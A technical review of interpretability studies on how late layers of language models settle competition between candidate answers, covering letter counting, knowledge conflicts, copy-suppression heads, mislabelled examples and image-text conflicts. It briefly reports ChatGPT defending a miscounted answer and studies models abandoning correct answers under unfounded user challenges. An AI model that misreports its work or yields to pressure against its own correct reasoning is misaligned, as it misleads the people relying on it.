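Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and layer and tested it on unseen words. At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80% accurate in most layers of all the models. In Qwen2.5-3B, they exceeded 90% in the early layers when they counted letters within single tokens. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80%. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but lose some of the information on the way to the answer position.

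They used two measures to follow the answer from there. The first, $\Delta$, is the right number's logit minus the average logit of the two leading wrong answers. The second, $\Delta_p$, is the probability of the model's final answer minus the probability of the right one. They applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and calculated how much each late component increased $\Delta_p$.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
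|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP, last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues describe these components as negative circuits that suppress the right answer. They found similar patterns in the larger and instruction-tuned models. They argue from this that models perform "competitive decoding", in which right and wrong answers coexist and suppression matters as much as amplification in deciding between them.

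A wider probability gap does not show that a component pushed a candidate down, because the gap also widens when only the wrong answer's logit rises. Suppose "1", "2" and "3" have equal logits and together hold all the probability. If the last layer adds 1 only to the logit of "1", the probability of "1" rises from 33% to 58% and each of the others falls to 21%. The gap grows by 36 points even though the layer lowered no logit. $\Delta$ has the same problem because it is also a difference between candidates.

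The gap must also be positive at the end, because the analysis covers only wrong answers and compares the right number with the number LLaMA finally outputs. Even if the last layers picked a number at random, the gap would still appear in those layers.

The study's figures for the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B raise further doubt. The layer reportedly raised the probability of the favoured answer by about 30 points, but its attention and MLP together widened the gap between that answer and the right one by only 17. If both figures are right, the right answer's probability must have *risen* by about 13 points in that layer. If the 30 points refer to the gap instead, the contributions of attention and MLP do not add up to the layer's total.

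Activation patching provided some separate evidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one late head's output from a prompt with the right count into an altered prompt moved $\Delta$ 10 to 15% in the wrong direction. The study places this head in the last layer but labels it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers. The test also used only prompts with a positive $\Delta$, where the model already favoured the right number, so it does not explain the errors in the logit-lens analysis.

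The probes may also be relying on simpler cues, such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more copies of a letter. Testing on new words prevents a probe from memorising counts but doesn't remove these cues. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a predictor that knew only a word's length and which letters it contained got 67.6% of letter counts right, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common count. Probes at the answer position beat that predictor in only 2 of 16 models. On a redesigned counting task where the cues were less useful, probes beat the best such predictor in 14 of the 16. Models therefore seem to carry some information about letter counts, but high probe accuracy on an ordinary word list greatly overstates how much.

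A fixed preference for "1" that outweighs weak evidence about the count would explain Qwen's errors at least as well as suppression would. Researchers could test this by comparing prompts where "1" is right with prompts where it is wrong. If the last layer raises "1" equally in both, it is adding a fixed preference. If it lowers "2" relative to an unrelated number such as "7" when "2" is right, it is suppressing the right answer.

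Current systems still make such mistakes at least occasionally. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT miscounted the e's in a word and then defended its answer, though one video can't show how often this happens. Datta and colleagues tested models of at most nine billion parameters that had to answer in one token, whereas a current system can spell a word out before counting.

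### Reading the state after a wrong answer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) also reports active suppression, using a method called forced-completion probing. One of the 300 questions is which number to dial for an ambulance in the US. Marín added either the right answer, "911", or a wrong one, "999", to the prompt and applied the logit lens at the added answer's position. The commitment ratio is the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

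With the wrong answer added, the average ratio fell to 0.08 (a margin of about −2.4 logits) in both LLaMA-2 13B, at 85% of the network's depth, and Mistral 7B, at 91%. It fell only to 0.32 in StableLM-2 1.6B and stayed at 0.50 in Qwen2 1.5B. Marín interprets the fall as the model retrieving the right answer and then driving the state away from it.

But by the time Marín reads the state, the model has already received "999" as input and is predicting what comes after it. The state may favour "999" simply because it still carries information about that token. When Marín added the right answer, the ratio rose to between 0.77 and 0.90, which fits this explanation because the state favoured the supplied answer in both cases. Marín acknowledges that the method shows how models process right and wrong continuations, not how they choose between them.

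The ratio has the same weakness as the probability gap in the letter-counting study, because it falls if "999" rises and "911" stays the same. The average for wrong answers also includes 52 neutral questions, where the choice between the two continuations did not depend on factual knowledge. A better test would measure the state just before the answer, when the model has not yet selected one, and compare "911" with an unrelated number.

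Marín also suggests that suppression appears only above a certain model size, because Qwen2 1.5B showed no effect. However, that model's probe results came from a "single valid layer", so the flat ratio may reflect a measurement problem. Even if the measurement is sound, a difference between models of 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters from different families is weak evidence of a size threshold.

### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other

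Components often partly cancel each other's output, even when no particular answer is involved. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not GPT-2 or Phi, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and it reached −0.4 in places.

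The reversal depends on what the previous layer writes. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer also removed some directions almost completely while reinforcing others. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

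Most of this cancellation happens in the first two-thirds of the network, before the late layers where candidates usually become visible in the logit lens. Two layers can also cancel each other along directions that barely affect any candidate's logit. A negative cosine similarity between layers is therefore not evidence that the second layer suppressed an answer.

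## When memory and the prompt supply different answers

An attention head that makes words already in the prompt less likely to be output helps the model when those words are wrong and hurts it when they are right. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, a model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from training. Researchers have studied this competition more closely than any other, partly because they know where each candidate comes from. Similar conflicts arise when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, or when its text contradicts an image.

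Which city is correct depends on the task. "Warsaw" is right if the statement about London is a mistake or a lie. "London" is right if the user is writing a novel set in an altered Europe. Similarly, a shop's chatbot should follow the price list in its prompt over any prices it learned in training. Relabelling the correct answer reverses the sign of the margin without changing anything inside the model, so "the remembered answer" and "the prompt's answer" are clearer terms than "right" and "wrong".

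### World capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. They let GPT-2 and Pythia models write a full sentence and checked which city it contained.

The more often a country occurred in the Pile, the 210 million documents that Pythia was trained on, the more often the models gave its real capital. They also gave the real capital more often when the city in the prompt was a common one, so they adopted "Palikir" more readily than "Beijing". Perhaps the models associate a famous city so strongly with its own country that they are less likely to name it as the capital of another. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the real capital more often, and this preference appeared first for the most common countries.

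To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues scored each one by how far it separates the two answers. If $a_h$ is the head's output at the last position, and $u_r$ and $u_p$ are the unembedding columns for the remembered answer and the prompt's answer, the score is

$$g_h = a_h \cdot u_r - a_h \cdot u_p.$$

A positive score means the head favours the answer from memory over the one in the prompt. But a head that adds 1 to the logit of "Warsaw" gets the same score as one that subtracts 1 from the logit of "London". Much of the later dispute about these heads comes from this ambiguity.

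Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads. Yu and colleagues scored them on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory, and then scaled the outputs of the most consistent ones. The head with the strongest effect was L15H7 (layer 15, head 7), which they call a memory head. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised prompt answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. Remembered answers fell by only 39 points while prompt answers rose by 60, so at least a third of the gain must have come from cases where the model had previously given neither answer.

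Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its effect rather than just removing it, so a head that had favoured "Warsaw" now favours "London". The result shows that one head can control the choice when researchers reverse its output, but it doesn't show that the head determines the choice in the unaltered model.

Moving answers the other way was much harder, as amplifying the memory head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the facts may be stored mainly in the MLPs, in which case changing attention alone would not bring them out. The same settings also failed on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many subjects, where both kinds of answer became rarer and invalid ones more common. Adjusting L15H7 is therefore evidently not a general way to choose between memory and the prompt.

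### Both answers in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built prompts from the CounterFact dataset. A typical one is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts each, comparing the next-token scores of the remembered answer (here "Apple") and the answer given in the prompt ("Google"). The remembered answer scored higher on only 4% of prompts in GPT-2 Small and 30% in Pythia-6.9B.

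In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens showed "Apple" most clearly at the position of "iPhone", and "Google" at its own position in the first sentence. The first MLP roughly doubled the average logit of the remembered answer at the second mention of the subject, from 0.9 to 1.93. At the last position, both answers' logits rose from below 1 to around 15 by the final layer, and the prompt's answer began to lead after the fifth of the twelve layers. Part of that rise may be common to every token in the vocabulary.

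Ortu and colleagues then measured how much each attention block and each MLP added to the gap at the last position. Attention contributed more in almost every layer. But this comparison counts only direct contributions, so if an early MLP supplied "Apple" and an attention head carried it to the last position, the contribution is counted as the head's.

Four heads (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10) strongly favoured the prompt's answer, "Google". L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of the total attention-head support for the remembered answer, "Apple". Surprisingly, heads on both sides attended mainly to "Google". L10H7 and L11H10 helped "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads did. They gave "Apple" itself less support than the average for their layers. McDougall and colleagues had already identified these two heads as copy suppressors.

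Removing both heads cut the share of cases in which the memorized answer won from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the heads matter at their normal strength. To strengthen them, Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's attention from the last position to "Google" by five. The memorized answer then won about half of the time. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the memorized answer's share from 30% to about 50%.

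The researchers point out that they altered only two of GPT-2 Small's 33,264 attention values, but the change was larger than that count suggests. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, but the researchers multiplied these two after the model had normalized them. A head that gave "Google" 40% of its attention would then give it 200%, and so write a stronger signal about that word than it could in normal use.

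The model also gave the answer from memory more often when the two answers were similar, almost 45% of the time in Pythia-6.9B for the most similar tenth of the pairs. Ortu and colleagues describe this as confusion between similar words, but overlap between the two words' unembedding columns could also explain it. The researchers measured similarity with a separate word-embedding model, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

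### What three reproductions found

Three studies from 2025 repeated this work, and all three confirmed that in GPT-2 the two answers compete mainly in the later layers and that a small set of attention heads drives the competition. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be, because they share a co-author, Maria Heuss, and at least two reused the original code and prompts.

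Ortu and colleagues had meant their original datasets to include only facts that each model completed correctly without the false sentence. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 Small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with stricter checks and got similar results.

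Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, added a control that the original study lacked. They amplified random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 Small as L10H7 and L11H10. The model mostly kept giving the prompt's answer when these random heads were amplified by up to a factor of ten, so the effect is specific to L10H7 and L11H10.

Both groups varied the wording. The table shows the share of all prompts on which GPT-2 Small gave the remembered answer, before and after a fivefold increase in the two heads' attention to the prompt's answer.

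| Form of the prompt | Source | Unaltered model | Heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", then the same sentence twice | Dotsinski and colleagues | 5.0% | 44.6% |
| "Review" in place of "Redefine" | Dotsinski and colleagues | 1.9% | 29.9% |
| "Validate" in place of "Redefine" | Dotsinski and colleagues | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| A question in place of the second sentence | Dotsinski and colleagues | 49.8% | 63.5% |
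| First sentence reworded to begin "Consider" | Campregher and colleagues | 21.9% | 76.5% |
| Both sentences reworded to begin "Many people know" | Campregher and colleagues | 0.1% | 29.9% |

Asking the model a question raised the likelihood of the memorized answer about as much as amplifying the heads did. With the original wording, the model could continue a sentence it had just read, and much of the advantage of the prompt's answer came from that repetition. The 4% in the original study therefore reflects this repetition as much as how GPT-2 Small weighs memory against new information.

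The results were also weaker in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head, L27H20, that strongly favoured the prompt's answer, while support for the remembered answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 raised the remembered answer's share from 15% to only 22%, and amplifying the two heads that most favoured memory had a similarly small effect. About half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. Either the choice between answers depends on more heads in this model, or the logit lens missed the important ones. Knocking out every head in turn, as in the coin puzzle, would help decide between these explanations because it doesn't depend on the lens.

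The prompts' subject matter was a bigger problem. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and product names in these fields often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contained the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the two heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither candidate.

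Much of what looked like memory in GPT-2 Small was therefore probably copying from a different word in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B depends less on such hints, which occur in only 29% of its prompts. On the rest, the same kind of change raised the share of remembered answers from about 30% to about 40%, still a modest gain compared with GPT-2 Small's main result.

Which answer a head favours may also depend on the category of the answers. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 favours the prompt's answer when the answers are places and the remembered answer when they are languages. Its average score across the dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. Campregher and colleagues found that the category of the answer affected heads' scores far more than the category of the subject did.

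### Recalling facts, suppressing copies or regulating them

The heads that favour memory might retrieve the fact, suppress whatever the model is about to copy, or control which word it copies. Any of these would give the heads a positive score $g_h$.

At least one head in GPT-2 Small seems to retrieve facts. According to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), L9H8 attends mainly to the country when the model has to name a capital. Its weights map the embeddings of some countries directly to their capitals, and it is active mainly on prompts about countries. But Ortu and colleagues did not single out L9H8, and the two heads that most favour memory in their prompts attend to "Google" instead of "iPhone".

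The counts from the question prompts are hard to explain as recall. Amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 made the model drop the prompt's answer on 1,996 of the 2,171 prompts where it had given it, but the model switched to the remembered answer on only 593 of them. On the other 1,403, it gave some third token. If the heads were writing "Apple", the model should have switched from "Google" to "Apple" far more often.

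The role of L15H7 in Pythia-1.4B is less clear. When Yu and colleagues broke down its weights into separate directions, many corresponded to geographical words, which suggests that the head handles information about places rather than truth itself. However, the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so we can't tell from the words whether the head promotes remembered cities or suppresses copied ones. Reversing a head that suppressed "London" would make it promote "London", which fits the large gain from sentences that had contained neither city. Yu and colleagues could have distinguished between these two roles by reporting the head's effect on each city separately, relative to an uninvolved city such as "Madrid".

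Campregher and colleagues ran the most direct test of general copy suppression by replacing the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt read "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Amplifying a head that opposes only false statements should not reduce accuracy here, but the heads evidently push down true words as well. As the researchers amplified them, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell steadily, to under 90% at a factor of five and under 70% at ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, mostly writing "the" or "also" instead of the right answer.

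The harm to true statements was smaller than the benefit on false ones. The same amount of suppression in both cases would produce this difference, so it does not by itself show a preference for truth. Suppose copying adds 3 to the logit of the stated company, memory adds 2 to the logit of "Apple", and "the" has a logit of 2.

| Statement in the prompt | "Apple" | "Google" | "the" | Top token after lowering the stated company by 2 |
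|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google developed the iPhone | 2 | 3 | 2 | "Apple" ties with "the", ahead of "Google" |
| Apple developed the iPhone | 5 | 0 | 2 | "Apple", with 3 |

The false answer loses its lead because only copying supports it, while the true one survives because both sources support it. The tie in the first row also shows why suppression so often results in a third token, since it lowers the score of "Google" too far for it to win but doesn't raise the score of "Apple".

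Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reached a different conclusion, describing the heads as copy regulators that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. They also found that amplifying several of the heads together had a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest, and that weakening the heads that copy increased this effect further.

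This reading makes most sense for prompts like the "Honda Aviator" one, which contain both a true and a false answer to copy. It is hard to reconcile with the harm that Campregher and colleagues saw when the prompt stated the truth. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers score the tokens. Wiegman and colleagues added a measure that normalises logits with the softmax, so the score for "Honda" rises whenever the logit for "Google" falls, even if no head has raised the logit for "Honda". Comparing the heads' contributions to "Honda" and "Toyota" would distinguish the two accounts. If the heads promote true copies, they should contribute more to "Honda" at their normal strength.

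General copy suppression is the best-supported explanation for what attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 do in GPT-2 Small. The evidence from Pythia-6.9B also favors this explanation but comes from fewer tests, and nobody has found a comparably influential pair of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Decoding methods for knowledge conflicts adjust the final scores, so they don't require an explanation of the heads.

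### A wrong letter after correct reasoning

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They asked each model a question, then challenged its answer eight times without offering new evidence. Some challenges were as mild as "Are you sure?", while two suggested a specific wrong answer. The researchers looked for cases where the written reasoning still reached the right answer but the model then gave a wrong one. In one example, Qwen3-32B's reasoning reached option C after a single "Are you sure?", but the model answered D.

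Once the reasoning is written out, the model can copy the correct letter from it, just as it can copy a letter the user suggested earlier. The competition is therefore no longer simply between memory and the prompt.

On 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 67. A judge model decided that the reasoning still favoured the right answer at the first such change in 50.7% of these cases. With reasoning switched off, there were 179 such cases and the share was 12.8%. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that reasoning creates the gap between what the model concludes and what it answers.

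The effect looks more modest in counts. The percentages correspond to about 34 mismatches with reasoning and 23 without it. On the same questions, reasoning reduced the other changes, in which the model's text no longer supported the right answer either, from about 156 to 33. Reasoning mainly prevented this ordinary capitulation, so mismatches made up a larger share of a much smaller total. Results on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, follow the same pattern. There were about 20 mismatches and 20 other changes with reasoning, compared with 12 and 70 without it.

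Li, Krishnan and Padman then read Qwen3-32B's next-token probabilities at the point between the reasoning and the answer letter. In 83.8% of the mismatches, the right letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. They conclude that something overrides the right letter between this point and the output, and suggest that the cause is late-layer competition with the letter the user proposed.

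The 83.8% figure is based on only 80 mismatches from a pool of 12,600 answers. To measure it, the researchers added a fixed phrase after the reasoning and compared only the valid answer letters. Other phrases gave between 83.8% and 91.2%, and the model's own phrasing gave 86.2%. The choice of phrase therefore matters little, but comparing only letters doesn't show that the model was about to write one.

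The logits already include the late layers' output, so those layers cannot override them within the same forward pass (the computation that produces one token). If the right letter had the highest logit in the pass that produced a wrong letter, the wrong letter could only have come from random sampling. A search for wrong answers would collect such cases.

Random sampling could account for some of the mismatches. In 200 cases where both the reasoning and the answer were right, the right letter had an average probability of 0.96, so sampling at a temperature of 1 would miss it about 4% of the time, producing many mismatches over thousands of answers. A lower temperature would produce fewer, but the study does not report the temperature used.

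Mismatches in the opposite direction make it less likely that chance explains all of them. In 197 cases, the reasoning reached a wrong answer but the model gave the right one. In these cases, the reading gave the right letter an average probability of only 0.05. If the model had picked the right letter by luck at that rate, nearly 4,000 answers, almost a third of the pool, would need to have had wrong reasoning.

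In both kinds of mismatch, the reading agreed with the reasoning, not with the letter the model then wrote. The most likely reason is that the reading and the letter came from different forward passes. A phrase placed directly after the reasoning can lead the model to copy the reasoning's conclusion. In the actual reply, the model may have written other words before the letter, and each token changes the input to the next pass. The result for the model's own phrasing counts against this explanation, but only if that phrasing was the exact text that preceded the wrong letter.

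Late-layer competition could still have produced the wrong letter in the forward pass that generated it. Li, Krishnan and Padman did not measure this layer by layer. Their main evidence is that the failures cluster in rounds 6 and 7, which they describe as the rounds where the user suggests a letter. But they also report shuffling the order of the challenges for each question, so that description works only if the round numbers refer to types of challenge rather than positions in the conversation. In the example with options C and D, the only challenge had been "Are you sure?", which doesn't suggest a letter.

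Recording the logits from the pass that produced the wrong letter would narrow down the cause. If the right letter had the higher logit, the error came from sampling. If the wrong letter did, researchers could measure how much each attention head contributes to the gap between the two logits. They could then replace the user's suggestion with a different wrong letter and check whether the same heads raise the new letter's logit instead.

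## At what depth the winner is settled

Li, Krishnan and Padman read the probabilities of the answer letters only after the last layer, so they could not see when the wrong letter took the lead. Applying the logit lens after every layer shows how the margin between two candidates develops. A model's commitment depth is the depth after which this margin no longer changes sides. If $m(\ell)$ is the margin after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the commitment depth as a fraction of the network is

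$$c = \frac{1}{L}\,\max\{\ell : \operatorname{sign} m(\ell) \neq \operatorname{sign} m(L)\}.$$

When models miscounted repeated words, for example, the wrong count became fixed at 85 to 93% of the network's depth.

Researchers have reported cases where the right answer leads in the middle layers but loses at the end, and cases where a wrong answer leads in the middle layers before the right one wins. Runs 1 and 2 in this table illustrate these two cases with invented margins.

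| Depth | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 50% | +1.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| 75% | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 90% | −0.8 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| 100% | −1.2 | +2.0 | +2.3 |

At these five depths, all three runs have a commitment depth of 75%, but run 3's margin dips below zero only once, by a tenth of a logit, which could be noise. A commitment depth therefore means little without the size of the margins around it.

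Commitment depth describes when the preference becomes stable in a particular measurement. It doesn't show where the outcome was caused. In one sense the prompt settles the winner before the first layer, because the same prompt always produces the same logits. In the coin puzzle, removing a first-layer head could reverse the outcome, although the lens showed neither name until much later.

### False examples in the prompt

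The best-known early evidence for the first path comes from prompts with wrongly labelled examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models up to 40 labelled texts and asked them to label another. The labels were all right in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, with every positive film review labelled "negative" and vice versa. The models had 410 million to 20 billion parameters and are now old.

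With wrong labels, GPT-J (six billion parameters) lost an average of 28 percentage points of accuracy across 14 datasets. The logit lens showed similar accuracy for right and wrong labels up to what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, after which the two diverged. The split came around layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. That is between a quarter and a little over half of the way through the model, well before what most studies call the late layers.

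To find out which components were responsible, the researchers zeroed everything after a chosen layer (16 in GPT-J), or only the attention heads or only the MLPs in those later layers. The table gives average accuracies, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Right labels, intact | Wrong labels, intact | Late heads zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed | All late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
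| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 61.7% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

The last three columns are for wrong labels. In GPT-J, the late heads account for nearly the whole effect. GPT-NeoX-20B shows hardly any effect at these layers. Even GPT-J's ten-point average difference means that a net of only about one prompt in ten went from right to wrong, so it doesn't show that most errors arose this way.

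Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and copy them. In a toy task, the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then gives beet as the next item to label. Such a head attends to the three "sport" labels. The five GPT-J heads that attended most to such labels raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's on average, while the difference for random heads was close to zero. Zeroing the five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 datasets, although the researchers had chosen them using only the toy task. When only half of the labels were wrong, zeroing them closed 15% of the gap.

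The study's title describes this as overthinking, but the later layers are also using the prompt's examples as intended. A user who swapped the two labels on purpose would want the model to follow the swap. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" as the labels for the film reviews, the middle layers did no better than chance. Their lead with the original labels probably came from an association between the review and the word "positive" that the model had made before taking the examples into account. The late heads then added the evidence from the examples.

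### Pictures that lose to text

Models that take both images and text show something similar when the two disagree. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models which of four descriptions matched a picture. When the pictures showed birds and the options left out species names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 64.9% of the time with four long descriptions, 93.4% when only the correct description was long, and 26.6% when only the correct one was short.

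The researchers applied the logit lens to 200 questions whose correct option was short, comparing only the four option letters. Each letter started near a probability of 0.25. In the 144 errors, the correct option fell to 0.10 over layers 20 to 28, while each long distractor rose to 0.31 on average. In the 56 successes, the correct option rose to 0.73 and each distractor fell to a reported 0.06. (That last figure is probably a slip for 0.09, since the four probabilities should add up to 1 and the study gives the ratio as eight to one.)

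Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress visual evidence in favour of a preference for long answers. As in the letter-counting study, a falling probability doesn't establish suppression. The correct option also started level with the others, so it had little lead to lose. Sorting the questions by their final answer also guarantees that the two groups differ at the end.

By another measurement in the same study, the bias began earlier, around layer 14 of 28, where a long distractor on average overtook the correct option and stayed ahead. The median commitment layer was 24, so the preference took about ten more layers to become final.

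The researchers tried a rule that switched to the prediction from layers 5 to 12 when it disagreed with the final answer in a way related to length. This raised accuracy from 26.6% to 45.5% when the correct option was short but lowered it from 93.4% to 24.7% when it was long. If the early layers had interpreted the picture correctly, the rule should have helped in both cases.

Random guesses from the early layers would give almost the same results. Suppose the rule only switches from a longer option to a shorter one, and the early layers pick one of the four options at random. When the correct option is short, the rule would fix a quarter of the 73.4% of answers that the model gets wrong, raising accuracy to 45.0%. When the correct option is long, it would keep only a quarter of the 93.4% that the model gets right, lowering accuracy to 23.4%. On these pictures, Qwen's early layers held little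 evidence for later layers to override. The early layers of InternVL-2.5-8B did better on dog breeds, where a similar switch gained 23 points and guessing would have gained about 15.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, present a clearer case. They paired pictures with false statements, such as a picture of a red car and a text that calls it blue. At each layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, they measured

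$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer from the picture})}{P(\text{answer from the text})},$$

which is the margin between the two answers. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly five times out of five when the text was true, so poor eyesight, so to speak, cannot explain the errors.

When the model followed the false text, the average margin favoured the picture's answer in the early and middle layers and the text's answer in the late ones. When the model answered correctly, the margin favoured the picture's answer throughout. Li, Cheng and colleagues also located the layer where each run's predictions changed most abruptly, typically about 75% of the way through the model. In 85% of the errors, the average margin was closer to the text's answer after that layer than before it. In 89% of the correct answers to conflicting prompts, it moved towards the picture's answer or held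 steady.

Those two percentages are weak evidence because every error in this group ends on the text's side by definition, so any run that starts level or on the picture's side has to move towards the text. The change of sides in the average is better evidence, but only if the early margins reflect a real preference for the picture's answer. They favoured that answer even in the first layers, where the answer position can hardly have taken in the picture yet, so the lens may partly favour certain words whatever the picture shows. If the true answers are usually the more common words, for instance, they could start ahead for that reason. Showing the same model a blue car with a text that calls it red would separate the two explanations.

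Visual and textual information can also be hard to tell apart once a model has mixed them. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) measured how much information about LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer came only from the image positions and how much came only from the text positions. The image's share peaked in the first two layers, and the text's share rose sharply from about layer 19. The study attributes this rise to the model having already copied visual evidence into the positions of the question. A late rise in the text's share may therefore include visual evidence, so it doesn't by itself show that the text overrode the image.

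### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

A study of the opposite path includes the kind of control that the red-car experiment lacks. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, wrote 278 pairs of short prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same two candidate answers but differ in one detail, such as a negation, that changes which one is right. An invented pair in this style would state that entry is allowed in prompt $a$ and not allowed in prompt $b$, and ask for "yes" or "no". At each layer, the lens gives a margin for each prompt, and Deng subtracts one from the other:

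$$m_x(\ell) = z_\ell(\text{yes} \mid x) - z_\ell(\text{no} \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{DiD}(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell).$$

DiD stands for difference in differences. If the lens gives "yes" a two-logit advantage at some layer whatever the prompt, that advantage is in both margins and cancels. If the word "not" had no effect at a layer, the DiD there would be zero. A negative value means the lens favours "yes" more strongly at that layer when entry is *not* allowed.

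Deng tested 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models got at least 97% of the pairs right, but in the middle layers the DiD often had the wrong sign before later layers corrected it. The wrong-dip is the furthest the DiD goes in the wrong direction between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. Because this is a maximum over many layers, it counts some noise as a dip. Even a DiD that only fluctuated around zero would have the wrong sign at some layers.

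A transplant test addresses this concern better than the lens does. Deng copied the state from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and let the remaining layers run. In all twelve Qwen2.5 models, these states pushed the output towards the wrong answer, which Deng calls the causal dip. Something in the middle-layer state therefore supports the wrong answer. The test doesn't show that the model would have given that answer in the original run, where later layers can attend to the full prompt again.

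The causal dip varied between model families, as did the effect of instruction tuning (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant).

| Model | Change in causal dip after instruction tuning | Paired *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
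| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

At three billion parameters and above, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models dip much further than their base versions, though the difference does not show in their final answers. Deng reads the negative value for Llama as a reversal and attributes the differences to each developer's training recipe. The Llama result is weak, since a *t* of −2.31 is unremarkable among nine comparisons and Llama's causal dip was already close to zero. The contrast between Qwen2.5 and the other models is solid, but its cause is less certain because the families also differ in their data and architecture.

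### Weakening the last layers

If late layers restore the right answer, weakening them should reduce accuracy mainly on pairs with large dips. Deng scaled down what the last 15% of the layers add to the residual stream, in the extreme case to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. The answers flipped for 11.0% of the third of pairs with the largest dips and for none of the third with the smallest.

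The difference was larger on another 200 pairs about who did what to whom, which Deng calls role binding. In the high-dip third, 29.3% of answers flipped, compared with 3.4% in the low-dip third. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 0%.

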